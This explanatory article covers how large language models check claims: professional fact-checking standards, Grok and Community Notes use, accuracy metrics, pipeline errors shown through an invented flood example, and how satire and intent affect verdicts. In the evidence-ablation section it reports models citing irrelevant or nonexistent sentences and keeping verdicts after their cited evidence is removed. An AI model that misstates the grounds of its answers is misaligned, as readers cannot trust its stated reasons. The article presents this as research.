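# Large language models as fact-checkers: how reliable they are, how they read intent and tone, and how they fail

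## What an AI fact-check is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI fact-check is a judgement by a large language model (LLM) on whether a claim is true. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text and respond to it, and many can also process images or video. A post may state the claim outright or lead readers to believe it without stating it. The model's verdict is usually a short written answer that amounts to "true", "false" or something in between. People typically get it from a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok.

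### What professional fact-checkers do

Researchers usually judge such answers by comparing them with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, people or organisations that publish researched verdicts under stated standards. They often take these verdicts from PolitiFact, an American site that rates statements by politicians, pundits and campaign groups.

*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) describes how the site chooses and rates claims. Its staff pick statements that rest on a verifiable fact, that matter, and that other people are likely to repeat. They don't check opinions, and they allow for some hyperbole in speeches. A writer researches the claim, interviews people on the record and drafts an article with a recommended rating, and then a panel of at least three editors decides the final rating. In PolitiFact's step-by-step account, the reporter contacts the speaker and outside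 experts before anyone considers which of the six ratings applies.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
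| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Only the bottom two labels, False and Pants on Fire, mean the statement is simply wrong. Mostly True, Half True and Mostly False depend largely on what the speaker left out, which is harder to judge. PolitiFact also rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. A model that answers years later, using later facts, can therefore be factually correct and still disagree with the published label.

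Many researchers reduce the scale to two labels, true and false. This makes scoring easy and raises the models' measured accuracy a little, because confusing False with Pants on Fire no longer counts as a mistake. The researchers also have to decide which of the two labels Half True falls under.

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, has rules for how its members check claims. Under IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, members use primary sources where suitable ones exist and check each key element of a claim against more than one named source. They set out the evidence for and against the claim, try to contact whoever made it, and correct their mistakes openly. They also provide links so that readers can repeat the work. An LLM that answers in seconds can look for sources and weigh them, but it does not contact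 the person who made the claim.

### Four ways people use LLMs to check claims

In the simplest kind of AI fact-check, someone pastes a claim or a screenshot into a chatbot and asks whether it is true. Nobody else sees the answer, so nobody else can object to it, and outsiders have trouble counting how often this happens. *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, cites a survey by the technology site TechRadar in which 27% of Americans had used AI tools instead of a traditional search engine. That figure covers every kind of search, so it is only a loose upper bound on how many Americans check claims this way.

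A reply bot answers questions publicly in a social media thread. On X, a user can write "@grok is this true?" under a post, and Grok typically replies within seconds. Grok is a general assistant that people sometimes use as a fact-checker. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and used another language model to sort them by purpose. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the prompts, and general questions made up 36.6%. Many of the rest were arguments, jokes or small talk.

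LLMs also write Community Notes. Users of X write these notes on posts, and a note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by the X engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), reports that X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. An AI writer goes through posts that users have questioned, researches them and drafts notes. Each note must fit in 280 characters, link to a source and class the post as either misleading or not misleading. This scale differs from PolitiFact's because an accurate statement can still mislead. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but AI now writes much of the text. Six AI accounts run by X itself wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful in September 2026, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*.

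Fact-checking organisations also use AI, mostly for the stages before a verdict. For its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), IFCN surveyed 141 member organisations in 71 countries about their work in 2025. It found that 53.3% had built AI tools into their routines and another 27.7% had tried some without adopting them. Only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%). Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to lead, down from 12.9% in the previous survey. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) links the uptake to the labour that verification takes and the difficulty of doing it at scale.

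### Where the answer comes from

An LLM can draw on what it retained from its training text, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that LLMs "don't have any existing corpus of information about what's happening currently". He thinks they help most with often-repeated myths that others have already debunked. If a model is asked about an explosion yesterday and has only its memory to use, it can judge only whether the story resembles older ones.

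Most current chatbots can add retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, usually by web search, and the model reads them before it answers. Retrieval can supply facts from after the model's training cutoff, provided somebody has published them and the software can reach the page. The misinformation researcher Renée DiResta faced both limits when she built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, as do the social platforms where election officials post explanations, so her bot had to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the information somewhere it could read. When a rumour is an hour old, there may be nothing to retrieve, because someone who knows the circumstances still has to find out what happened.

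The sources a search finds may be poor. Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica told DW that untrustworthy sources will most likely produce untrustworthy answers, whether the sources come from training data or search.

Researchers can test a model's memory by giving it only the claim, then add evidence to see what changes. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a large test in which 15 models predicted which of PolitiFact's six labels each of more than 6,000 claims had received. The models struggled, but curated evidence helped. Leakage can inflate scores on such tests. PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online, so the verdict on an older claim may be in the model's training data or turn up in a search. The score then overstates how well the model can judge a claim nobody has checked.

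Readers often cannot tell what an AI's reply is based on. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied requests that users made to Grok on X in January and February 2026, and used another LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify the replies. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. Most of those answers would not meet the IFCN's rules on sources.

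### Why use grew in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and let users write notes instead. PolitiFact says that under the old arrangement Meta identified suspect posts, fact-checkers chose which ones to investigate, and Meta reduced the reach of those they found false or misleading. The programme continued in other countries but provided less money. Its average share of revenue among the organisations that IFCN surveyed fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and 38.3% of organisations cut staff in 2025. The Reporters' Lab (2026) at Duke University counted nearly 440 fact-checking projects in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year before.

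Grok launched as a reply bot on X on 7 March 2025. The news site Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" became the most common message to the bot over the next six months. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

Meta's retreat probably did little to send people to Grok. Meta's partners worked on Facebook and Instagram, while Grok replies on X, and people would likely have used it anyway because tagging it is free and brings an answer in seconds. There is better evidence that Grok drew effort away from volunteer fact-checking on X. In a working paper summarised by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, the number of contributors,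 notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. But three months is a short period from which to project a trend, and something else could have lowered participation in the same weeks.

### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all posts that a checker labels correctly. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes, so researchers often also report two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of false posts that the checker flags as false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true posts that it wrongly flags as false.

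A user who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on the share of posts that are false. For example, if half of 2,000 posts are false, a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 15% flags 900 of the 1,000 false posts and 150 of the 1,000 true ones, so 900 of its 1,050 flags are right, or about 86%. If one post in twenty is false, it flags 90 of the 100 false posts and 285 of the 1,900 true ones, so only 90 of its 375 flags are right, or 24%. The percentage falls because the checker has far more true posts to flag by mistake, even though its error rates are the same.

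The share of true posts differs this much and more between real collections. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of those by the fact-checking site Snopes, ended in True or Mostly True. If Half True and everything below it counted as not true, a model that answered "not true" to every PolitiFact claim would score about 89%. On X, Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts users asked about, and judged 51.4% of them true. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they cannot establish how many of the posts really were true, and the percentage leaves out the fifth of answered posts on which its verdict was mixed. Still, a test built on PolitiFact's claims has a very different mix of true and false claims from the one a model gets on X. False posts are presumably rarer in an ordinary feed, where nobody has picked out the doubtful ones.

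Macro F1 guards against a high score won by favouring the common label. For each label, researchers first work out precision (of the posts given that label, the share that deserve it) and recall (of the posts that deserve it, the share that get it). For the label "false", recall is the same thing as sensitivity. The two combine into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

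Macro F1 is the plain average of these numbers over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It runs from 0 to 1.

Chance-corrected agreement deals with luck. Two raters who both call most posts false will often agree even if neither has read them. The usual statistic, kappa, measures how far they get beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

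Suppose a model and a fact-checker label the same 100 posts. Each calls 80 of them false and 20 true, and their labels match on 80 posts. By chance, they would agree on 68% of posts, with both saying "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 80% agreement is rather modest here.

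Applied to the checker from the 2,000-post example, and to a useless one that calls every post true, the measures come apart:

| | Checker, half of posts false | Checker, one in twenty false | "Always true", one in twenty false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% | 95% |
| Flags that are right | 86% | 24% | no flags |
| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, the useless checker wins.

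The choice of labels also affects agreement. When Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, the two agreed on 84%, with a kappa of 0.76. On the 72 replies that both had marked true or false, they agreed on 99%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer was mixed, so a study that drops mixed answers leaves most of these disagreements out of its count.

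These two people were only recording what Grok had answered. Judging the posts themselves is harder, even for professionals. In a study by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite, three hired fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If a model scores low against any one of them, the difficulty of the posts may be as much the reason as the model's errors.

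## How a model gets from a post to a verdict

A verdict on a post depends on several smaller decisions, such as which claim to check and which pages to believe. A mistake in any of them can make the verdict wrong, and an accuracy figure doesn't show where the mistake happened. An invented post helps illustrate these decisions.

### One post, eight steps

A user shares a photograph of a bus in floodwater up to its windows. The caption reads, "Station Road this morning. The council cut the flood budget by 40% last year." Heavy rain flooded parts of the town of Harwick overnight, but the photograph is from a worse flood in 2019. The council's flood budget fell last year from £5 million to £3 million. The missing £2 million had paid for a flood barrier that was already finished, and maintenance spending stayed the same. A good fact-checker would say that the photograph is old and that the figure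 is right but misleading.

The model first has to pick out what the post claims, if anything (a joke may claim nothing). This post makes two claims outright, about the photograph and the budget, and implies that the cut made the flooding worse. An old newspaper and the council's accounts would settle most of this, but a model that reads the post as a complaint about the council may answer that it is an opinion and can't be checked.

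Next, the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "This morning" needs a date and "the council" needs a name. If the caption becomes "Station Road in Harwick has flooded", the date is lost and the model rates the claim as true. Such errors may be fairly rare in tidy text. For *VetScore* (2026), researchers checked 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions, which a model had split into separate claims. They found problems in 11, mostly minor, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Viral posts are messier and probably harder to rewrite.

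Splitting a claim into parts lets a model search for evidence on each. "The council cut the flood budget by 40%, so Station Road flooded" contains a figure, an event and a cause. A model that checks the sentence as a whole may confirm the figure and call the whole claim true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a recurring error. But according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves verdicts when each part has its own evidence and the labels on the parts are reliable. Otherwise it may make no difference or make the verdict worse.

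The model then generates search queries. The obvious query repeats the post's words, "Harwick council flood budget cut 40%", and mostly returns pages that repeat the figure. The page that explains the figure is about a finished barrier and shares almost no words with the query. Without that page, the model rates the budget claim as true and adds no context.

A search can return far more text than the model gets to read, so the software has to choose which passages to pass on. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gave the model at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. Suppose a search for copies of the Harwick photograph finds the 2019 newspaper page and thirty reposts from today. The reposts match the caption better and fill all eight places, so the model doesn't see the 2019 page and concludes that the picture is new.

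The remaining sources may disagree. Harwick's council says in a press statement that it "has not cut flood protection", while its audited accounts show the budget falling by £2 million. A model that trusts the statement because it is official will call the 40% figure false. Models are also poor at reporting that evidence conflicts. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, used two sets of claims that include a label for conflicting evidence, and most systems had an F1 below 0.2 on that label. The low scores are partly due to the label's definition, which covers both sources that contradict each other and claims that cherry-pick the evidence.

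A model can reason correctly and still choose the wrong label. Eight of the ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues compared sometimes contradicted themselves in this way. The researchers describe a model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to their country. The model found the sentence that contradicted the claim and reasoned that the claim was wrong, but then labelled it "supported". The same error on the Harwick post would put the label "true" above an explanation that the photograph is from 2019.

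Finally, the model writes its explanation, often in a sentence or two. If a post about a budget cut uses an old photo, the explanation "False. This photo was taken in 2019" is correct about the photo, but many readers will think the budget cut is false too.

### A pipeline or a single answer

Some fact-checking software runs these steps one at a time, prompting the model separately for each and storing the result before the next. Engineers call this a pipeline. A chatbot typically does everything within a single answer. It may search several times, but it doesn't have to rewrite or split the claim, and the user mostly sees the final text.

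People can inspect each step of a pipeline. If it gets the date of the Harwick photograph wrong, an engineer can check whether the search missed the 2019 page or the selection dropped it. But each step works from what the previous one passed on. If rewriting the post removes "this morning", later steps may be unable to recover it, whereas a chatbot still has the original post.

More elaborate procedures have not reliably produced better verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with four alternatives that planned several searches or asked follow-up questions. The alternatives needed roughly two to nine times as many calls to the model and were not clearly more accurate. The most elaborate one was 14 to 23 percentage points less accurate, partly because the model often failed to produce its intermediate answers in the required form. The model was small, and a larger one might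 do better. But Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, also found that two specialised pipelines scored lower than the same models using a plain search tool.

### Scoring a post on four properties

A single label doesn't suit the Harwick post, because the photograph and the statement mislead in different ways. VeriTaS, the collection of 25,000 test claims that Rothermel and colleagues built from the work of 104 fact-checking organisations, scores four properties separately:

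- Authenticity: is the photograph or video a genuine recording?
- Contextualisation: does the post present it as what it is, with the right place, time and event?
- Veracity: is the statement true?
- Context coverage: does the post include the context that readers need to avoid a false impression?

Each score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means complete uncertainty. A score below −1/3 counts as a no and one above 1/3 as a yes. Four LLMs read the fact-checker's article, and each picks one of seven values spaced a third apart. The benchmark uses the average of their scores, but drops the claim if they differ by more than 1. The overall score, which the researchers call integrity, is the lowest of the scores for contextualisation, veracity and context coverage. Authenticity doesn't count directly, presumably because a fabricated picture doesn't mislead anyone if the post says it is fabricated.

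The photograph in the original Harwick post is authentic but seven years old, so the post fails contextualisation with a score of −1, and the scoring stops there. Now suppose another user posts the same sentence about the budget with a photograph taken on Station Road this morning.

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 1 | The photograph is genuine |
| Contextualisation | 1 | It shows the right street on the right day |
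| Veracity | 1 | The budget did fall by 40% |
| Context coverage | −2/3 | The post omits the finished barrier and the unchanged maintenance spending |
| Integrity | −2/3 | Lowest of the last three |

The −2/3 for context coverage could come from four models scoring it −1, −2/3, −2/3 and −1/3. The post fails even though its only statement is true. If the benchmark averaged the last three properties, the post would score 0.44 and pass.

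Only 192 claims in VeriTaS have a negative score for context coverage, while 12,453 have a negative overall score. This is surprising because three of PolitiFact's six labels depend largely on what the speaker left out. Some claims never receive a context score because they have already failed on the picture or the statement. Even so, a model could do well on VeriTaS while missing most misleading omissions.

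### How errors add up

Suppose a verdict depends on getting four steps right, and each goes right 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently, all four go right in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). For eight steps, the figure is 43%.

In practice, the steps are not independent. An obscure, badly worded post is harder to rewrite, search for and judge, so failures tend to fall on the same posts. In the four-step example, every step would go right on 90% of posts if all the failures fell on the same 10%, and on 60% if no two failures fell on the same post. There is some evidence that difficulty clusters, at least at the judging step. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence on 215 claims that were definitely true or false. None of the models answered "not enough information" on 76 of the claims, while at least seven did on 26.

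An early mistake also affects the later steps. If the search misses the page about Harwick's barrier, the model can't use that page, however well it judges evidence. But a later step sometimes makes up for an earlier failure. A model whose training text covered the 2019 flood might date the photograph correctly even after a useless search. The share of correct verdicts can therefore be higher than the share in which every step went right.

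### Testing the steps separately

Researchers can locate errors by replacing one step with a near-perfect version and measuring how much the verdicts improve. To test the search step, Usmanova and colleagues gave two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models evidence from a simple word-matching search, then evidence that human annotators had picked. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher with the annotators' evidence.

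The same study also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. It scored 81% with no evidence, 38% with search results and 87% with evidence picked by humans. The poor evidence from the search was much worse than none, perhaps because the prompt asked whether the evidence confirmed or contradicted the claim and often it did neither. The pattern was the same on 55 climate claims from social media, but the gaps were smaller, with scores of 69%, 60% and 71%.

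These figures don't cleanly separate search from judgement. AVeriTeC came out in 2023, so many of the verdicts may have been in the model's training data, which would help explain the 81%. The human-picked evidence consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote, and an answer can reveal the fact-checker's conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses the fact-checking article as evidence, but guards against this problem by first having a model delete every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict.

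Pavlíček and colleagues tested a small version of Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims, some from AVeriTeC and the rest from two sets based on Wikipedia. They made the search almost certain to succeed by limiting it to tiny collections of passages chosen by annotators. A single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet the system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which the model had all the evidence.

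The most common of these errors was answering "not enough information" about a claim that was definitely true or false. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the evidence was complete. In 15 of the 33, the model itself gave this answer, for example because it didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. In the other 18, the model's verdict was overridden by automatic rules, which the developers had written to stop the system from asserting things it couldn't support. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim reported what somebody had said, and it misfired on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that answering "false" every time would have scored.

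The researchers then ran the same claims against full collections, including nearly 21 million passages from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Missing evidence explains only part of the drop. The correct answer for some of the Wikipedia claims was "not enough information". The tiny collections often had nothing on the subject of these claims, so the model correctly gave that answer. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and usually gave a firm verdict anyway.

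Both search and judgement therefore cause many errors, and which causes more depends on how easy the evidence is to find. Search is probably the bigger problem for a post that is an hour old, while a model checking a myth that fact-checkers have debunked many times is more likely to misjudge the evidence it finds. Pavlíček and colleagues got their exact numbers by testing one small model on claims they had already used while building the system, so those numbers may not apply to current chatbots.

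Another approach is to grade the work at each step. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models from 2024 and 2025 split claims, summarise evidence and justify their verdicts. A panel of four LLMs then ranked the models by comparing their work in pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts (66.5%) but ranked fourth for its work, while OpenAI's o3 ranked first for its work and got 65.0% of verdicts right. Llama 4 Maverick came fifth on verdicts and twelfth on its work. The panel's choices matched those of human experts in only 75 of 100 comparisons, so small differences in rank mean little.

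Lin and colleagues also took the 85 claims that every model had judged correctly and reversed their meaning. Average accuracy dropped from 100% to 68%. The models may have memorised the original claims, but some drop was inevitable because the researchers chose only claims with perfect scores.

### Taking the evidence away

If a model's verdict rests on the evidence it cites, removing that evidence should change the verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, using claims that were definitely true or false. A model read a numbered list of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences behind it. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, four times in all. Ideally the model would switch to "not enough information" as soon as the supporting sentences were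 gone.

The table shows results on FEVER, a large set of claims based on Wikipedia. The last two columns give the share of original accuracy each model kept, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
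| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini initially labeled 87% of the claims correctly and still gave the same correct labels to 39% of them after the sentences it had cited were deleted. Keeping the label was sometimes legitimate, because the remaining sentences may also have supported the verdict. But that explanation becomes less plausible with each deletion, and the models sometimes cited sentences that were irrelevant or didn't exist. On scientific claims, which the models probably knew less about, all four untrained models kept less than 10% of their accuracy after four deletions.

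One version of Llama was trained on claims with their evidence and the right answers. The other was also trained on copies of those claims without the supporting sentences, and was taught to answer "not enough information" to those. The two versions were equally accurate when given all the evidence, but only the second depended on it, a difference that an accuracy test alone could not have shown.

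Keeping the verdict can be reasonable, just as a person who knows that Queen is a British band won't start doubting it because one web page has disappeared. But the citation then misleads readers about where the answer came from, and the model's memory may be out of date for recent events. The models in this test were small or fairly old, so current chatbots may behave differently.

### Whether the explanation gives the real grounds

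A model's explanation can give good reasons for a verdict even if the model reached that verdict in another way. Deletion tests give evidence about how the model reached its verdict. To see whether the reasons are good, *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared models' explanations with experts' explanations for 84 false health claims. Each claim misrepresented a real scientific study, and the models received its full text.

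GPT-5 correctly called the claims incorrect 75% of the time, but its explanation included a line of reasoning that matched the experts' for only 32% of them. Qwen3-32B was right 73% of the time and matched the experts' reasoning on 15% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 45% and 8%.

A model's reasoning can differ from the experts' and still be sound. The researchers broke each explanation into arguments and checked whether those that differed from the experts' were faithful to the study, relevant and sufficient for the verdict. Including the arguments that matched the experts', 80% to 87% of each model's arguments passed. Most of the others were faithful to the study but too weak to justify the verdict, and 6% to 9% of all the arguments had no support in the study. The check was not very strict, because one researcher, who knew which model had written each argument, judged faithfulness,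 and the three models under test judged relevance and sufficiency.

All three models did better when they were not given the study. Working from memory alone, GPT-5 labelled 85% of the claims incorrect, Qwen3-32B 82% and Claude Opus 4.7 77%. The experts' reviews are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But every claim in the set was false, so a model that tended to label any health claim incorrect would also have scored well.

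## What a poster's intent and tone change about a fact-check

A fact-checker has to know what a poster is claiming before checking it, and the words alone don't always make that clear. In Harwick, the invented town with the flooded bus, 400 drains were blocked and the council has repaired 120 of them. The sentence "The council has repaired every drain in Harwick" is therefore false, but the right reply to it depends on who posts it and where.

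### One false sentence in four settings

A satire site runs the sentence as a headline above an interview with a man in a canoe. A resident posts it sarcastically under a photograph of a flooded street, meaning roughly the opposite. The council leader, who is up for re-election, posts it from her campaign account. Someone else takes a screenshot of the satire site's headline, crops out the site's name and shares the picture without comment.

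| Setting | What the poster asserts | What readers may believe | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire site | Nothing about drains, though the headline mocks the council's boasts | Most see the joke, but some believe the headline | "This is from a satire site. The council has repaired 120 of 400 blocked drains." |
| Sarcastic reply | The council has neglected the drains | The council has repaired few drains, or none | "The poster is being sarcastic. The council has repaired 120 of 400 blocked drains." |
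| Campaign account | The council has repaired every drain | The same | "False. 280 of the 400 blocked drains still need repair." |
| Cropped screenshot | Unclear | The council has repaired every drain | "This headline began as a joke on a satire site. 280 drains are still blocked." |

A checker that looked only at the words would answer "false" all four times. In response to the sarcastic reply, it would be correcting the resident for something he doesn't believe. His real point would still be wrong if he means that the council has repaired nothing, because it has repaired 120 drains.

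Someone who shares a screenshot of a satirical headline may believe it, find it funny or want to fool people. A fact-checker can't tell which from knowing that the satirist was joking, because the person sharing the headline didn't write it.

### What people say, mean and cause

Speech act theory, which grew out of the philosopher J. L. Austin's work, deals with what people do by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is how the speaker means the listener to take it. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has the same content whether its force is that of a prediction, a command or a threat. In Harwick, the council leader asserts that the drains are fixed. The satirist only pretends to assert it, much as novelists pretend to make assertions in the philosopher John Searle's account of fiction.

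Asserting something also differs from convincing anyone of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can promise or assert something by saying that they are doing so, but can't persuade a listener that way. A politician may therefore assert a falsehood that nobody believes, and readers may come away from satire with a false belief that the satirist never asserted.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the words. They assume the speaker is cooperating, so they expect remarks to be true, relevant, clear and informative enough. Grice calls these expectations maxims. When a speaker openly breaks one, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would make the remark cooperative. He calls such a meaning an implicature.

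Irony depends on what the speaker and audience both know. In one of Grice's examples, a man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." His audience knows about the betrayal and realizes he is aware that they know, so they conclude that he means the opposite. Someone who had never heard of the betrayal might take him at his word.

A speaker can also break a maxim without making it obvious, which may mislead listeners. The council leader's false post works only if voters don't notice that it is false, unlike the resident's sarcasm, which depends on readers noticing.

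The two posts have the same literal content, that every drain is repaired. The council leader's implied claim is that her council has protected the town, her intent is to win votes, and the effect is what voters end up believing. The resident's implied claim is that the council has failed, and the intent is to criticise it. But a reader who misses the sarcasm may form the same false belief as a voter who trusts the leader.

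According to Grice, to work out what a speaker implies, listeners need the conventional meaning of the words, the conversational maxims, the context and some background knowledge, and speaker and listener must both know that they share these. A language model has learned a lot about words and conversation, but if it receives only the text of the resident's reply, it lacks the context that the street in the photograph is under water.

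### Poe's law

In 2005 Nathan Poe wrote on a Christian internet forum that someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it included a smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. People now apply this observation, known as Poe's law, to parodies of extreme views of every kind.

Suppose an anonymous account posts, "If your house floods, you should have bought a better one." A comedian could write that to mock people who have no sympathy for flood victims, or one of those people could write it and mean it. The text would be the same in both cases, so neither a person nor a model, however capable, could tell which was meant without knowing something about the account.

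### Which cues survive copying

Most of what gives away a poster's intent lies outside the sentence:

| Cue | In a cropped screenshot | When a model sees only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Account name and biography | Lost, and the sharer's take their place | Lost |
| Outlet, including any satire notice | Lost | Lost unless the text names it |
| The author's earlier posts | Lost | Lost |
| Replies | Lost, though new ones may appear | Lost |
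| Exaggeration | Kept if it is in the part that remains | Kept |
| Watermark or logo | Kept only if the crop misses it | Lost |

Exaggeration is the sign of satire that best survives copying, but many readers miss it. Snopes has had to reassure people that Beanie Babies from the 1990s did not contain spider eggs, and that a dog with a slice of ham on its face was not badly burned. It counts these among the most viral questions it has handled. Snopes says that other sites copy satire without its labels and that many people see only a headline in a feed. It compares this to a newsstand that hands customers pages torn from dozens of magazines.

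Software can drop cues to a poster's intent and tone before the model receives the post. In X's guide for developers of AI note writers, the sample data include each post's text, identification number and edit history, but nothing about the author. A developer could presumably look up the account separately, but without that step the model won't know who is speaking.

Another option is to warn the user that a text's tone may have made the result unreliable. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates a text's risk of being viral misinformation from features such as emotional language and faulty logic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scores these features and also irony, which the researchers say can make the other scores unreliable. The irony score raises a separate "caution index" but does not change the risk estimate. Irony makes up only a third of the caution index,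 so a text with the highest possible irony score and no other source of doubt gets 33 out of 100. A user who looks only at the risk estimate could still take a joke for misinformation.

### Two opposite errors

A checker that treats a joke as an assertion is unfair to the author and can cost them money. In 2018 Facebook put a warning on a story by the Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site, after Snopes debunked it. The Babylon Bee complained, and Facebook removed the warning and told Poynter (2018) that the "false" rating had been a mistake. Under the Facebook rules quoted in Lead Stories' *Satire Policy*, a "False" rating reduces a post's reach, and repeat offenders can lose advertising income. Most of these penalties don't apply to posts rated "Satire".

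Volunteers make this error too. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025), in *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, studied public notes on posts that volunteers had classed as satirical. One post used an edited screenshot to claim that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the like button, a running joke on the site. Volunteers wrote four notes on it, and X showed one to everyone. The researchers suspect that such notes do well because people with different politics can easily agree that the picture is fake.

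The opposite error is to excuse a falsehood as a joke. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, describes pages that publish invented stories of strange crimes and accidents in the style of a news site, with the word "satire" in tiny type or on a different page. It rates these stories "False". Individual posters can also wait for criticism and then say they were joking. They are then denying that they ever made a claim, rather than admitting that they made one and withdrawing it.

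If a checker has only the text to go on, making it more willing to see jokes will lead it to mistake fewer jokes for serious claims but more serious claims for jokes. A checker that isn't limited to answering "true" or "false" can avoid some of both errors by giving a conditional answer, such as "If this is meant seriously, it is false because 280 drains are still blocked."

### Whether intent should affect the verdict

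Some fact-checkers and researchers hold that a verdict should depend only on whether the claim is true. Under Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*, each rating applies to the exact wording of the claim. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of LLMs on Chinese news claims, adopts a definition of misinformation that applies "regardless of intent". One good reason to ignore intent is that a false cure can harm a patient whether or not the poster believed in it. Another is that outsiders can rarely prove what a poster was thinking. A checker who tries to judge intent may also recognize a joke more readily when it comes from their own political side.

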